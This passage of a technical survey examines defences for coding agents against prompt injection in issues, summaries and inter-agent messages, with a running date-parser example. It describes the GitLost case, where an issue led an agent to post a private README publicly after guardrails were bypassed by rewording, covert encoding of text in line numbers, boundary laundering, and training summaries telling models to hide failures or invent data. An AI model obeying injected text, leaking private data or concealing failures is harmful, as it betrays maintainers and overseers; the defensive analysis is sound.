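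One update to a vendored package can replace thousands of lines, including the third-party comments that *GitInject* counts as untrusted, and reviewers rarely read every line. A test fixture may come from an outsider even more directly. If a user attached a log file to a bug report and the maintainer saved it as a fixture for the date parser, any instructions in that log are now merged content. Generated files can carry text from whatever the generator read.

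A designer could add the origin of each file to its label. Vendored code would get the level of the people who wrote it, a fixture the level of whoever supplied it, and a generated file the lowest level among its inputs. GitHub's documentation includes no rule of this kind. The maintainer would need to record which folders hold each kind of file and protect that record from outside changes. The agent would then lose access to some files it needs, since a repair to the date parser may depend on a fixture that came from a stranger. The maintainer would have to endorse that fixture or give the agent a restricted way to use it.

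These labels would also have to apply where the agent reads the files. A coding agent usually works on a copy of the repository on disk and opens files with shell commands. GitHub's gateway filters requests to GitHub, so text read from the disk reaches the model without a label.

Setup steps that fetch data before the agent starts also bypass some of the rules. GitHub runs their requests through a proxy that enforces the minimum level but doesn't apply blocked users, trusted users, approval labels or refusal labels. If a setup step saves an issue's whole discussion to a file, the file could include a comment by a blocked account whose author association meets the minimum. It would also lack an outsider's issue that the maintainer had endorsed.

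The text that triggers a workflow also reaches the agent by a separate route. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an activation stage that sanitises the title and body of the triggering issue before passing them to the agent. This stage disables mentions of users, converts HTML tags, removes control characters and replaces links to untrusted sites. These changes prevent several technical tricks, but they would not remove a plain English request for a new build setting. A maintainer who relies on integrity levels therefore needs to check that an issue below the chosen minimum can't start the job.

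### GitLost and the secrecy of private repositories

Even a perfect integrity label does not determine what an agent may publish. Levi demonstrated the danger in *GitLost* on 6 July 2026 for the security company Noma. The demonstrated workflow started whenever somebody assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

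Levi's team opened an issue in a public repository, written as a plausible request from a vice-president of sales who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from that repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but Levi got past them by trying variations of the request until one containing the word "Additionally" worked.

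The attack needed no password or code, but it did need a permissive workflow. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and a maintainer has to configure extra authentication before it can read other private repositories. The attack also depended on how issues were assigned. An automation assigned them, so a stranger could start the agent by filing an issue. If a person had read each issue before assigning it, the assignment would have been a rough form of endorsement.

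A confidentiality label could have stopped the leak even after the model had followed the instruction. GitHub calls this a secrecy label and tags each response from a private repository with the repository's name. An agent that has read the private README would have the label {private repository}. A public comment has the empty label, { }, because anyone may read it. An agent may write only to a destination whose label contains everything in its own, and {private repository} ⊄ { }, so the monitor would refuse the comment.

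GitHub Next's undated post acknowledges that the system tracked these labels without enforcing them and so couldn't prevent leaks between repositories. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's documentation from April, suggests how such leaks could happen even though the gateway already checked writes. The configuration used the repositories the agent could read to set the list of secrecy tags that the output channel would accept. For an agent that could read all repositories, the channel accepted every tag, and for one that could read a single named private repository, it accepted that repository's tag. The list didn't depend on who could read the resulting comment, so an agent could publish whatever it was allowed to read.

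This appears to have changed. GitHub's *feat* (2026), an addition to the workflow compiler merged on 12 July, refers to default protections against flows from private to public repositories in version 1.15.0 of the gateway's specification. One seems to let a workflow read only public repositories, and the other depends on whether the destination is public. GitHub merged the addition six days after Levi's disclosure, but it doesn't mention GitLost, and the specification already contained the protections by then. The addition also doesn't show how many existing workflows have the protections in force.

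The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that the flaw had no code fix and that, according to the researchers, none was possible. It is plausible that no code fix can stop the model from following instructions in an issue, but ordinary code outside the model can prevent the leak by blocking public posts that contain private data. Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost* lists two of Noma's recommendations that work outside the model, which are to give agents only the permissions they need and to restrict what they may post in public.

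The July addition lets maintainers turn off the new protections, since some projects publish material from private repositories on purpose. Maintainers can exempt particular servers or allow all such flows, though the compiler's strict mode rejects the blanket exemption. A maintainer who uses the blanket exemption in a workflow that strangers can trigger, and gives the agent access to private repositories, recreates the conditions for GitLost.

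## Separating the model that reads issues from the model that edits code

When filtering by author, the maintainer of the date parser can either have the agent work on issue 412 without the report or let it read the report with the injected sentence included. A third option is to split the agent, so that one model reads the issue and another edits the code. How secure this split is and how much it limits the agent both depend on what the reading model may pass to the editing model.

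### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this split for personal assistants that handle email. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, written in ordinary code, sits between them. It carries out the privileged model's actions and stores the results in variables that the privileged model can pass to a tool by name but cannot read.

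In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names a variable, $VAR1, to hold it.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it in $VAR1 without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary in $VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the step is complete.
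6. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary on the user's screen.

Willison assumes that the quarantined model could start obeying an attacker at any moment. If it does, the summary may be false, but the assistant won't delete the user's mail, because the model that read the injection has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes agents that separate the models this way and follow a fixed plan. In these agents, a compromised reader "can only make an answer wrong", though the plan then uses the wrong answer.

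The protection fails if the controller lets any of the text reach the privileged model, which can easily happen by accident. If $VAR1 holds a file name taken from an issue and no such file exists, a typical error message repeats the name, so the privileged model reads words that the contributor chose. Error messages can also leak private information to an attacker. In the same formal account, showing refused requests with their arguments can reveal information about private notes that influenced the quarantined model's answer, but showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

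Opaque variables are also dangerous when they are used. If the privileged model passes $VAR2 to a shell as a command, whoever wrote the issue has chosen the command, even though the privileged model never read it. Willison later credited CaMeL, a system that checks where each value may go, with addressing a flaw in his pattern. He had called the pattern "pretty bad" from the start because it also makes assistants more complicated to build and worse to use.

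### Why the pattern can't repair the date parser

Suppose the maintainer tells a Dual LLM agent to fix issue 412. The privileged model has the controller store the issue in $VAR1 and has the quarantined model write a description of the bug, which goes into $VAR2. The privileged model must then choose a file to open and a change to make without seeing the contents of either variable. It can read the project's code, but with 2,048 files and no symptom to look for, it would have to guess what the contributor reported.

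The quarantined model could instead write the whole patch and store it in $VAR3. The privileged model would then tell the controller to apply the patch without reading it, and the injected sentence could make the patch also change the build configuration. The agent might well fix the bug this way, but the contributor would control the edit.

An email summary avoids this dilemma because a person reads it at the end, but in a bug fix, a model needs the description earlier to decide what to change.

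*Twin Agent* reports a test of the extreme case, in which the editing model can receive nothing from the reading model. The test used 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, while the fully separated agent fixed none and had an attack success rate of zero.

### Letting only numbers and fixed choices cross

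Willison's pattern is slightly less strict than this extreme case. It lets the quarantined model sort text into a fixed set of categories, if ordinary code confirms that the output is exactly one of them before passing it on. Jacob and colleagues turned this exception into a general design, type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model may return only integers, floats (numbers with a fractional part), booleans (true or false), choices from a fixed list, and lists or records built from these. The design excludes free text because it could carry another injection to the privileged model.

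For some tasks, this defence has little effect on the agent's success rate. Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent whose quarantined model reads each product review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent succeeded on 22.4% of a difficult set of tasks, compared with 21.8% without the defence, while attack success fell from 31.7% to zero. A scheduling agent that received proposed meeting times as choices from a fixed list of slots succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% without the defence.

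A bug report is much harder to reduce to a form. Jacob and colleagues chose the fields below for their bug-fixing agent. The values are examples that might suit issue 412.

| Field | Permitted values | Issue 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | One of 52 kinds of bug | improper parsing |
| Fix scope | Small local fix, fix at several sites, or complex fix | small local fix |
| Code regions | A list of any length, each entry with the four fields below | one region |
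| File index | The file's position in a sorted list of the project's files | 731 |
| Role | One of eight roles, such as suspected source of the bug or helpful context | suspected source |
| Start line | An integer | 88 |
| End line | An integer | 104 |

This set of values is the handoff. To produce it, the quarantined agent reads the report and investigates a copy of the repository. The agent is a modified mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent that acts entirely through shell commands. Because it has tools, an injection could make it misuse them. To contain the damage, the system discards this agent's copy of the code and starts the privileged agent on a clean one. This works only if the quarantined agent has no other way to affect the clean copy or the real repository, such as through a shared folder or a password.

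Ordinary code then converts the handoff. Before the run, a program sorts the project's file paths and numbers them from zero, so it can replace 731 with an existing path and the quarantined agent never writes a path itself. To keep the channel this narrow, the code should also reject unknown fields, text in place of a number, file indexes above 2,047 and line numbers past the end of the file. If a developer later found the handoff too terse and added an optional "notes" field, that would undo the protection.

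A planner model receives the converted handoff and a clean copy of the repository, and writes three independent plans for a fix in plain English. A judge model, which has read the bug report and the quarantined agent's attempted fix, compares the plans in pairs and returns the number of the best one. The judge can use anything in issue 412, including how the contributor wants the year "70" interpreted, without passing on the report's prose. But it can only choose among plans that the planner wrote without seeing the issue, so it can't correct them if all three assume the wrong century.

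The privileged agent is an ordinary mini-swe-agent that receives the handoff and the winning plan instead of the bug report. It edits and tests in the usual loop, starting from the suspected lines, and submits its changes as a patch.

### The cost in repaired bugs

Jacob and colleagues tested this design with GPT-5.2 on 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
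|---|---|---|
| Utility | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| Attack success rate | 98.9% | 0% |

The defended agent repaired 81 bugs, about two-thirds of the 123 that the undefended agent repaired, which is a large loss for a maintainer who wants the agent to clear a backlog. Jacob and colleagues point out that the defended agent's 45.0% is close to the 48.0% that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved on SWE-bench Lite without any defence, and they expect stronger models to improve the result. That is plausible, since a stronger model can probably infer more about a bug from its location.

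The selection of reports probably makes the design look better than it is, because Jacob and colleagues used a model to remove feature requests, which depend even more on prose than bug reports do. They also needed considerable testing on 52 reports set aside for development before they settled on these fields. A team with a different kind of project might have to repeat that work.

The zero also reflects only one attack, a sentence at the end of each report that asked the agent to create a file called "pipipi.py". The attack succeeded if the patch contained that file. No field in the handoff can express this request, so the experiment confirms that the code enforces the design. That is worth checking, but the experiment provides no evidence about attackers who adapt to the handoff.

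### What the missing prose contained

Jacob and colleagues attribute the lost utility to the natural-language context in real issues. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) identifies the traceback, the stated requirement and the reproduction code as the main signals that guide an agent to a bug and its repair. The handoff preserves most of the traceback's information about the bug's location, but it loses the expected behaviour (which year "70" should produce), the steps that reproduce the crash, and any constraints on the fix, such as a request to leave four-digit years unchanged.

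Extra typed fields might recover part of this. The suggestions here extrapolate from the published design, and their effect on utility is unknown.

- An error type, chosen from Python's built-in exceptions and those the project already defines, would tell the privileged agent which crash to look for.
- For the expected behaviour, the handoff could give a choice between "returns a value" and "raises an error", with an integer for the expected year.
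- For reproduction, it could give the number of an existing function and typed arguments. In issue 412 these might be the date parser and the integers 3, 4 and 70.
- Constraints could be booleans, such as whether the function's interface must stay the same.

The reproduction fields look the most valuable, because ordinary code could turn them into a test. It would build the date from the three integers, call the parser and compare the result with the expected year. The privileged agent would then have a failing test, which is much more useful for its loop of editing and testing than a label like "improper parsing". This would work less well for bugs that depend on exact text, such as a date with unusual punctuation. A designer could represent that text as a list of character codes, but then the integers would spell out whatever the contributor wrote.

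A fixed form also requires the designer to predict what the privileged agent will need. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent decide what to ask as it works. The agent browses web pages on which software has replaced all untrusted content with labelled placeholders. It can ask a quarantined model any question about a hidden item, and it chooses the type of the answer when it asks. A coding agent could use this method to ask questions that the designer of a general bug report form would be unlikely to anticipate. For example, an agent fixing issue 412 could read the date parser, notice that the code doesn't specify the century, and ask whether the contributor expects the 1900s, expects the 2000s or doesn't say.

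This method preserved utility on ten purpose-built websites for all three privileged models that Nikolić and colleagues tested, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On tasks using GitLab, a code-hosting site, it preserved most of the utility, and recovered the rest when a user could approve short pieces of extracted text. These tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a fact on a page, mostly need far less information than a repair does. Still, the results suggest that part of the loss in bug fixing comes from having to send everything at once.

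Integrity labels could recover more information from issue 412. The maintainer's comment that "70" must mean 1970 has the level "approved", so the privileged agent could read it in full while receiving only typed values from the report. Together, the comment and the typed values give the location, the kind of bug and the correct century. This works only if the maintainer has commented and the comment doesn't quote the contributor.

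Even short strings may be unsafe to allow. For agents that have to consult untrusted documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that a quarantined model convert it into a strict description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubted that this was safe, since a name like "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance" fits within the limit and hints at a command that deletes files. Restricting the quarantined model to function names that already exist in the repository would avoid the problem, but the model could not then mention a new one.

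A structured format also doesn't help much if some of its fields hold prose. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) connected a model that read emails to a model that could send them, using a form with fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. Injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. None of the 649 attacks they replayed succeeded in the end, but the attacks came from a contest against single agents, and nobody had adapted them to pass through a summary.

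### Whether a list of numbers is harmless

The security argument for typed handoffs is that numbers and fixed choices can't resemble an instruction. This is convincing for a single integer between 0 and 10, but weaker for the list of code regions, because the quarantined agent can make that list any length.

The amount of information is easy to estimate in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one of 2,048 files takes 11 bits. If no file has more than 1,024 lines, choosing a start line and a later or equal end line takes about 19 bits, and choosing one of eight roles takes 3. The bug category and fix scope together add about 7 bits, since log₂(52 × 3) ≈ 7.3. A handoff with *n* regions can therefore carry about

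7 + 33*n* bits.

Ten regions carry 337 bits, enough for 42 characters of ordinary text, and without a cap on *n* the number of bits has no upper limit. An attacker who controlled the quarantined agent could use the start lines as character codes, so that regions starting at lines 114, 117 and 110 spelled "run".

The privileged model would have to notice that the numbers encode a message, decode it and decide to obey it. This seems very unlikely when its prompt presents the numbers as line numbers, but relying on that means predicting how a model will behave, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. A cap of five regions would reduce the maximum to 172 bits and probably make the system only slightly less useful, since a report that implicates more than five places is of limited help. The number of questions in Nikolić and colleagues' design needs a similar cap, because a long enough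 series of yes-or-no answers can also encode a sentence.

False locations are a more practical worry, and an attacker can supply them without writing any code. Suppose the contributor invents a traceback that blames the function that checks signatures on downloaded packages. The quarantined agent may accept it and return that function's lines with the category "incorrect conditional logic" and the role "suspected source". The privileged agent is then told that a security check is faulty, and it has no way to question the source. It might read the function and find nothing wrong, or it might loosen the condition until the supposed bug goes away. The planner faces the same choice, and the judge, which has read the contributor's false report, may prefer whichever plan fits it.

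Jacob and colleagues exclude deception through false reports from their threat model, but it works well against undefended agents. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), 46 of 51 malicious issues led SWE-agent to produce a patch that served the attacker. Of 14 attempts to bring back a security hole that the project had already fixed, 13 succeeded. A typed handoff would probably stop some of these attacks, since many need the agent to write particular code. However, reopening an old hole may only require pointing the agent to the line that closed it.

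The test for a stray file would count such a patch as a successful defence. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, which counts an attack as successful when the patch passes the functional tests and contains the vulnerability the attacker wanted. Until someone applies a measure like this to typed handoffs, their resistance to misdirection is unknown.

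Ordinary prose can also reach the privileged agent, because an integer in the handoff can point to it. If a test fixture that the maintainer saved from an earlier bug report contains an injection, the contributor can file a new issue whose traceback mentions that file. The handoff then gives the fixture's index and line numbers with the role "helpful context", and the privileged agent opens the file and reads the injection in full. The controller also inserts the file's path into the prompt, and that path is text that somebody chose.

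Jacob and colleagues guarantee a safe patch because the inputs to the planner and the privileged agent contain no injections. That holds only if every file those agents might open is trustworthy. A designer could assign numbers only to files that the maintainers wrote and reviewed, so that a handoff couldn't point to a fixture or a vendored package. The privileged agent might still read the same text in search results or in the output of a test that prints the fixture.

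## How summaries and hints carry injected content between components

Jacob and colleagues' typed handoff keeps a bug reporter's prose away from the model that edits the code, but it loses about a third of the repairs. The obvious way to recover some of them is to let the model that reads the report add a sentence or two. Many coding agents already pass prose between components for other reasons. They summarise their own work when the context window fills up, and some write instructions for other agents.

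A summary of untrusted text is still untrusted, because the model that wrote it read the text and may have followed instructions in it. If a quarantined model's summary of issue 412 mentions the build configuration, nobody can tell from the summary alone whether the model was accurately reporting the contributor's request or obeying the injected sentence. The summary may even be more dangerous than the issue, because it can drop the contributor's name from the request and restate it as "Remaining work: fix the parser and update the build configuration", which looks like the agent's own plan.

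### How much a short message can carry

A length limit restricts what a compromised reader can send. One way to compare limits is by capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages a channel allows. ASCII has 95 printable characters, including the space, so each character can carry log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits. The file and line counts below come from the typed handoff.

| Message | Possible messages | Capacity |
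|---|---|---|
| One file index | 2,048 | 11 bits |
| Three line numbers | 1,024³ | 30 bits |
| One hint of 50 characters | 95⁵⁰ | 328 bits |
| One hint of 100 characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| Twenty hints of 100 characters | 95²⁰⁰⁰ | 13,140 bits |

A file index and three line numbers take up 41 bits, enough to encode six printable characters. A 100-character hint has sixteen times that capacity, and if the reader can send a new hint at every step, the total grows with the length of the task. An uncompromised reader uses little of this capacity, because nearly all 100-character strings are gibberish, but a designer who assumes that an attacker controls the reader has to count all of it.

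A channel's capacity doesn't directly measure the harm it can do, because even a single bit can do damage if it decides whether the agent closes an issue or edits a file. The harm also depends on how the privileged model processes the message. The model would have to decode a sentence hidden in line numbers, but it reads a hint in the same language as its instructions.

### Twin Agent

*Twin Agent* describes a system that accepts this risk but tries to send only what the next step needs. Its Explore Agent reads the issue, the repository and a record of the work so far, but can't act. A separate Safe Agent, which can't read the issue, reads and edits the repository and runs commands. Before each step the Safe Agent takes, the Explore Agent may send it a hint of up to 100 characters.

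The idea comes from video compression, where an encoder saves space by storing only the difference between a frame and a prediction of that frame. Let T be the trusted material, U the untrusted issue and I_t the record of the Safe Agent's work up to step t. An undefended agent would choose its next action as π(T, U, I_t). The two agents instead compute

H_t = π_e(T, U, I_t)

A_t = π_s(T, H_t, I_t)

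where H_t is the hint and A_t is the action. The ideal hint brings A_t as close as possible to the undefended agent's choice without exceeding the length limit. The system doesn't actually solve this optimisation problem. The Explore Agent's prompt asks it to judge whether the Safe Agent needs another fact from the issue to choose the same next command, and to send either that fact or nothing. The prompt forbids guesses and repeats.

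For issue 412, the first hint might be that the date parser crashes on two-digit years. The Explore Agent could then send nothing more while the Safe Agent finds the parser, and mention the century only when the Safe Agent has to choose one.

Three safeguards apply to the hints. Ordinary code truncates or blocks any hint over the length limit. A detector, a model with a short prompt about suspicious content, checks each hint and blocks any it flags. The Safe Agent's prompt also instructs it to treat hints as background information and never as commands.

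Fully separated agents repaired none of the 232 reported bugs. With the same model, GPT-5.2, Twin Agent repaired 62.5% of them and the undefended agent repaired 61.2%, so the hints recovered all of the utility lost to separation. Injections succeeded in 97.0% of runs against the undefended agent and in none against Twin Agent. The 1.3-point difference in repair rate is three bug reports, which is weak support for the suggestion in *Twin Agent* that a more compact context helps the agent work.

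Unlike those injections, the ones in a second experiment were designed to beat Twin Agent. An attacking model wrote hints aimed at the Safe Agent and revised them over 100 rounds, using the detector's prompt and verdicts as feedback. The experimenters then added instructions to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to forward one of these hints word for word. In a separate check, the Explore Agent complied every time. Of the 232 full runs, a malicious hint got past the detector at least once in 57, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 (4.7%).

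None of these hints had worked when the experimenters checked only the Safe Agent's next command, so a single-step test would have missed the weakness. *Twin Agent* describes one failed run in which the hint resembled an ordinary bug report and the Safe Agent spent several steps investigating it. Such hints are hard for a detector to catch because the Explore Agent is supposed to send descriptions of bugs. The experimenters reran the 11 failed cases five times each without another failure and attributed the original failures to randomness in the model's output, but an attacker can get more attempts by filing more issues.

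A hint can also do harm without redirecting the agent. For example, the hint "Reporter expects 70 to mean 2070" fits within 100 characters and comes directly from the issue, as the prompt requires, but it leads to a wrong patch that the benchmark wouldn't count as an attack.

The experimenters also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters and tried removing it. Longer hints increased both the repair rate and the attack success rate. The repair rates in this comparison come from only 20 bug reports, too few to identify the best limit precisely. The detector and the warning each made the Safe Agent more secure, and using both worked best. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per task as the undefended agent.

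Results outside coding are more mixed. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 200-character limit, attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1% while overall utility stayed about the same (61.9% and 62.9%), but utility on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark, 3.3% of attacks still succeeded with each of two models, even though nobody had adapted the attacks to the defence.

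*Twin Agent* acknowledges that its design has no formal guarantee. The design assumes that few short injections can both evade the detector and hijack a strong model. This depends on how models behave, so a maintainer would have to retest it with every new model. The Safe Agent also reads project files and command output directly, so injections in test fixtures and vendored code can still reach it, as they can with the typed handoff.

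### Summaries an agent writes for itself

Even an agent that isn't split into components passes summaries to itself, through a process called compaction. When its context window is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the session, discards most of the history and continues from the summary. If the agent has read issue 412, the summary will probably contain some of the issue's content.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex running compaction locally. In all of them, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. They found the same placement in the code of eight other harnesses. The user role implies that the user wrote the summary, but a model wrote it after reading everything in the session.

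This placement undermines reference monitors that take their policy from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model read the request and list the permitted tools and arguments before the agent uses any tools. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new list for every request, because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases with one fixed list, compared with 41 of 60 with new lists. After compaction, however, the latest user message is the summary, so Progent bases its list on the summary.

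In banking tasks from AgentDojo, a summary in the user's position led Progent to write permissions that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When the same summaries were presented as tool results, the permissions did not change in any of 28 cases. Something similar could happen with issue 412, where the maintainer's request to fix the parser gives no permission to edit the build configuration, but a summary that lists the edit as unfinished work might give that permission.

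Progent could grant the wrong permissions even when the user had already supplied the right information. In one test, the user gave a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker's notice listed a different account but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions based on the user's own messages never did. When the stronger GPT-5.5 wrote the permissions from the summary, they still allowed the attacker's account in 59% of cases.

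When GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, they marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked details written as ordinary data. Removing the details from the summary doesn't always stop the attack either. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that had dropped the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the transfer, often because they didn't restrict the recipient.

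Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how far better summaries or detectors could help. Suppose a system receives only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate source, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two situations. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. The system's chance of accepting a value depends only on the text, so it can't differ between the two situations by more than the text does. If the distance is 0.1, for example, a system that accepts 95% of legitimate values must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates legitimate text perfectly, the distance is zero and the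 system accepts both equally often. The contributor's false claim about the year 70 is like this, because an honest contributor could have written the same sentence about a project that used the other century.

Under their remedy, the witnessed-request gate, the agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the permissions receives only the user's own messages, word for word. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, using a key that the agent's tools can't reach. After compaction, the gate checks that the tags are valid and that the messages are complete and in order. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. Without the completeness check, an attacker could remove a message in which the user cancelled an earlier request.

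In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs where the agent read the summary as a user message, 7 attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it. The agent completed 9 user tasks without the gate and 13 with it. Presenting the summary as a tool result raised completed tasks to 19, compared with 27 in the runs without compaction, and still prevented every attack. A harness needs the tags only when the agent can write to where the messages are stored. Coding agents often can because they edit files, and Claude Code, for example, keeps its session records in files.

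The gate can't settle choices that the user leaves to a document. If the maintainer asks the agent to make "whatever changes issue 412 needs", the gate can't tell from the request whether that includes changes to the build configuration.

### False permissions without an attacker

Summaries can also include permissions that nobody granted, even without an attack. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested small models on synthetic record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. At compaction, the agent wrote a summary, and a new instance of the model continued from it without seeing the original request. Two AI readers then compared the summaries with the ledger.

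On one set of new tasks, the two models wrote false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries, and unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Of 42 false approvals across three sets of tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had later withdrawn, and 21 followed a comment by someone with no authority to approve. The second pattern is a particular concern for public repositories, where anyone can comment that a change to the build configuration doesn't need approval.

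To test whether these false sentences affected the next instance, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran it again with neutral filler in their place. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but there were 25 when Chu replaced other sentences instead. Chu decided to pool those runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The evidence that false restrictions affected the next instance is weaker. In the test Chu specified in advance, removing them reduced requests for confirmation only from 126 to 119 in 148 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.58).

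Changing the agent's standing instructions had a clearer effect. They originally included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Requests for approvals that the ledger required barely changed.

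The problem isn't confined to small models, though the larger ones used in commercial coding agents may behave differently. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries that two of its models wrote during training. Some contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data, and OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's.

### Messages between agents

Delegation also passes one model's output to another as instructions. When Claude Code delegates part of a task to a sub-agent, the parent agent writes the prompt that becomes the sub-agent's first user message, as Fei and colleagues saw in 78 transcripts. If the parent has read issue 412, that prompt is tainted, but the sub-agent treats it as a request from its user.

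*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that injected content passed between components can defeat a system even when each of its agents is secure on its own. All the agents in the paper use CaMeL, in which a privileged model writes a program for the task before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program and keeps the data out of that model's prompt.

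In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain an injected request to email the records to an outside address. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator changes its program. The coordinator puts the summary into its instruction to a notification agent, whose privileged model reads the injected request as part of the instruction and adds the email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another.

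They also argue that the problem can arise in any tree of two or more agents in which at least one reads untrusted data. That agent must have a parent or a child. If the agents are flexible enough to use one result in the next request, some legitimate task will lead one of them to include the untrusted data in an instruction to another. Securing each agent separately therefore can't guarantee that the whole system follows a trusted plan.

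Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts: "message", which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and "variables", which holds opaque variables for that agent's program to use. The sending agent's interpreter rejects any call in which "message" depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies to the data.

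To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in AgentDojo among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is only about nine attacks, all of which used boundary laundering, so the benchmark offers limited evidence for Multi-CaMeL's extra protection. The demonstration and the general argument are more persuasive.

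On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the drop came from CaMeL itself, mainly because its programs can't add a step when the data shows that one is needed.

Multi-CaMeL doesn't remove all of the attacker's influence. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing program runs, including which of two prepared instructions goes to another agent. The interpreter also misses some implicit flows, so a value that depends on untrusted data could still enter an instruction with a trusted label. Denning illustrated this problem with Fenton's program. Multi-CaMeL protects only agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single parent.

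For issue 412, a coordinator could send an editing agent the message "Fix the bug described in the variable *report*". The injected sentence couldn't redirect the editing agent's privileged model, but that model also couldn't read the bug report. Multi-CaMeL keeps this separation across agents, so it has the same difficulty that made the Dual LLM pattern unsuitable for repairs.

### Rules for labelling a summary

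The studies support the following rules for prose passed between components, but no study tested all of them together in a coding agent.

1. Apply the join rule to everything in the writer's context, including material the summary doesn't mention. If an agent has read both issue 412 and the release password, even its summary of the maintainer's request is untrusted, and only people who may read the password may read it.
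2. Store the label outside the text, where no model can change it. A note such as "this came from an untrusted issue" may help the next model, but an injection could make the summarising model leave it out.
3. Keep the label when a summary is short, passes a detector or appears as a user message. Only endorsement of the exact text should raise it.
4. Copy trusted messages separately, word for word and with their own labels. Take permissions, approvals and withdrawals from these copies and never from the summary.
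5. Send the label along when a summary goes to another agent, and deliver the summary as data.

To produce a trusted summary, a designer can have ordinary code select trusted material by its labels, then have a model summarize it in a fresh context that contains nothing else. For issue 412, the summary could cover the maintainer's request and comment, and the privileged model could read it in full alongside typed values from the contributor's report.

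## Planning before reading, and why bug reports make it hard

A model that sees only trusted material can write the agent's whole plan as well as a summary. In plan-then-execute, the privileged model fixes the sequence of actions from the trusted request alone, before the agent fetches any untrusted text. Data that arrives later can fill in arguments, such as the body of an email, but can't add a step. This property is called control-flow integrity, meaning that every action the agent takes belongs to a plan the attacker didn't help write.

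Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include plan-then-execute among six design patterns. The action-selector pattern is stricter because the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results. Plan-then-execute returns the results to the model but doesn't let them change the choice of actions. In code-then-execute, the plan is a program that can call quarantined models to process text, as in CaMeL.

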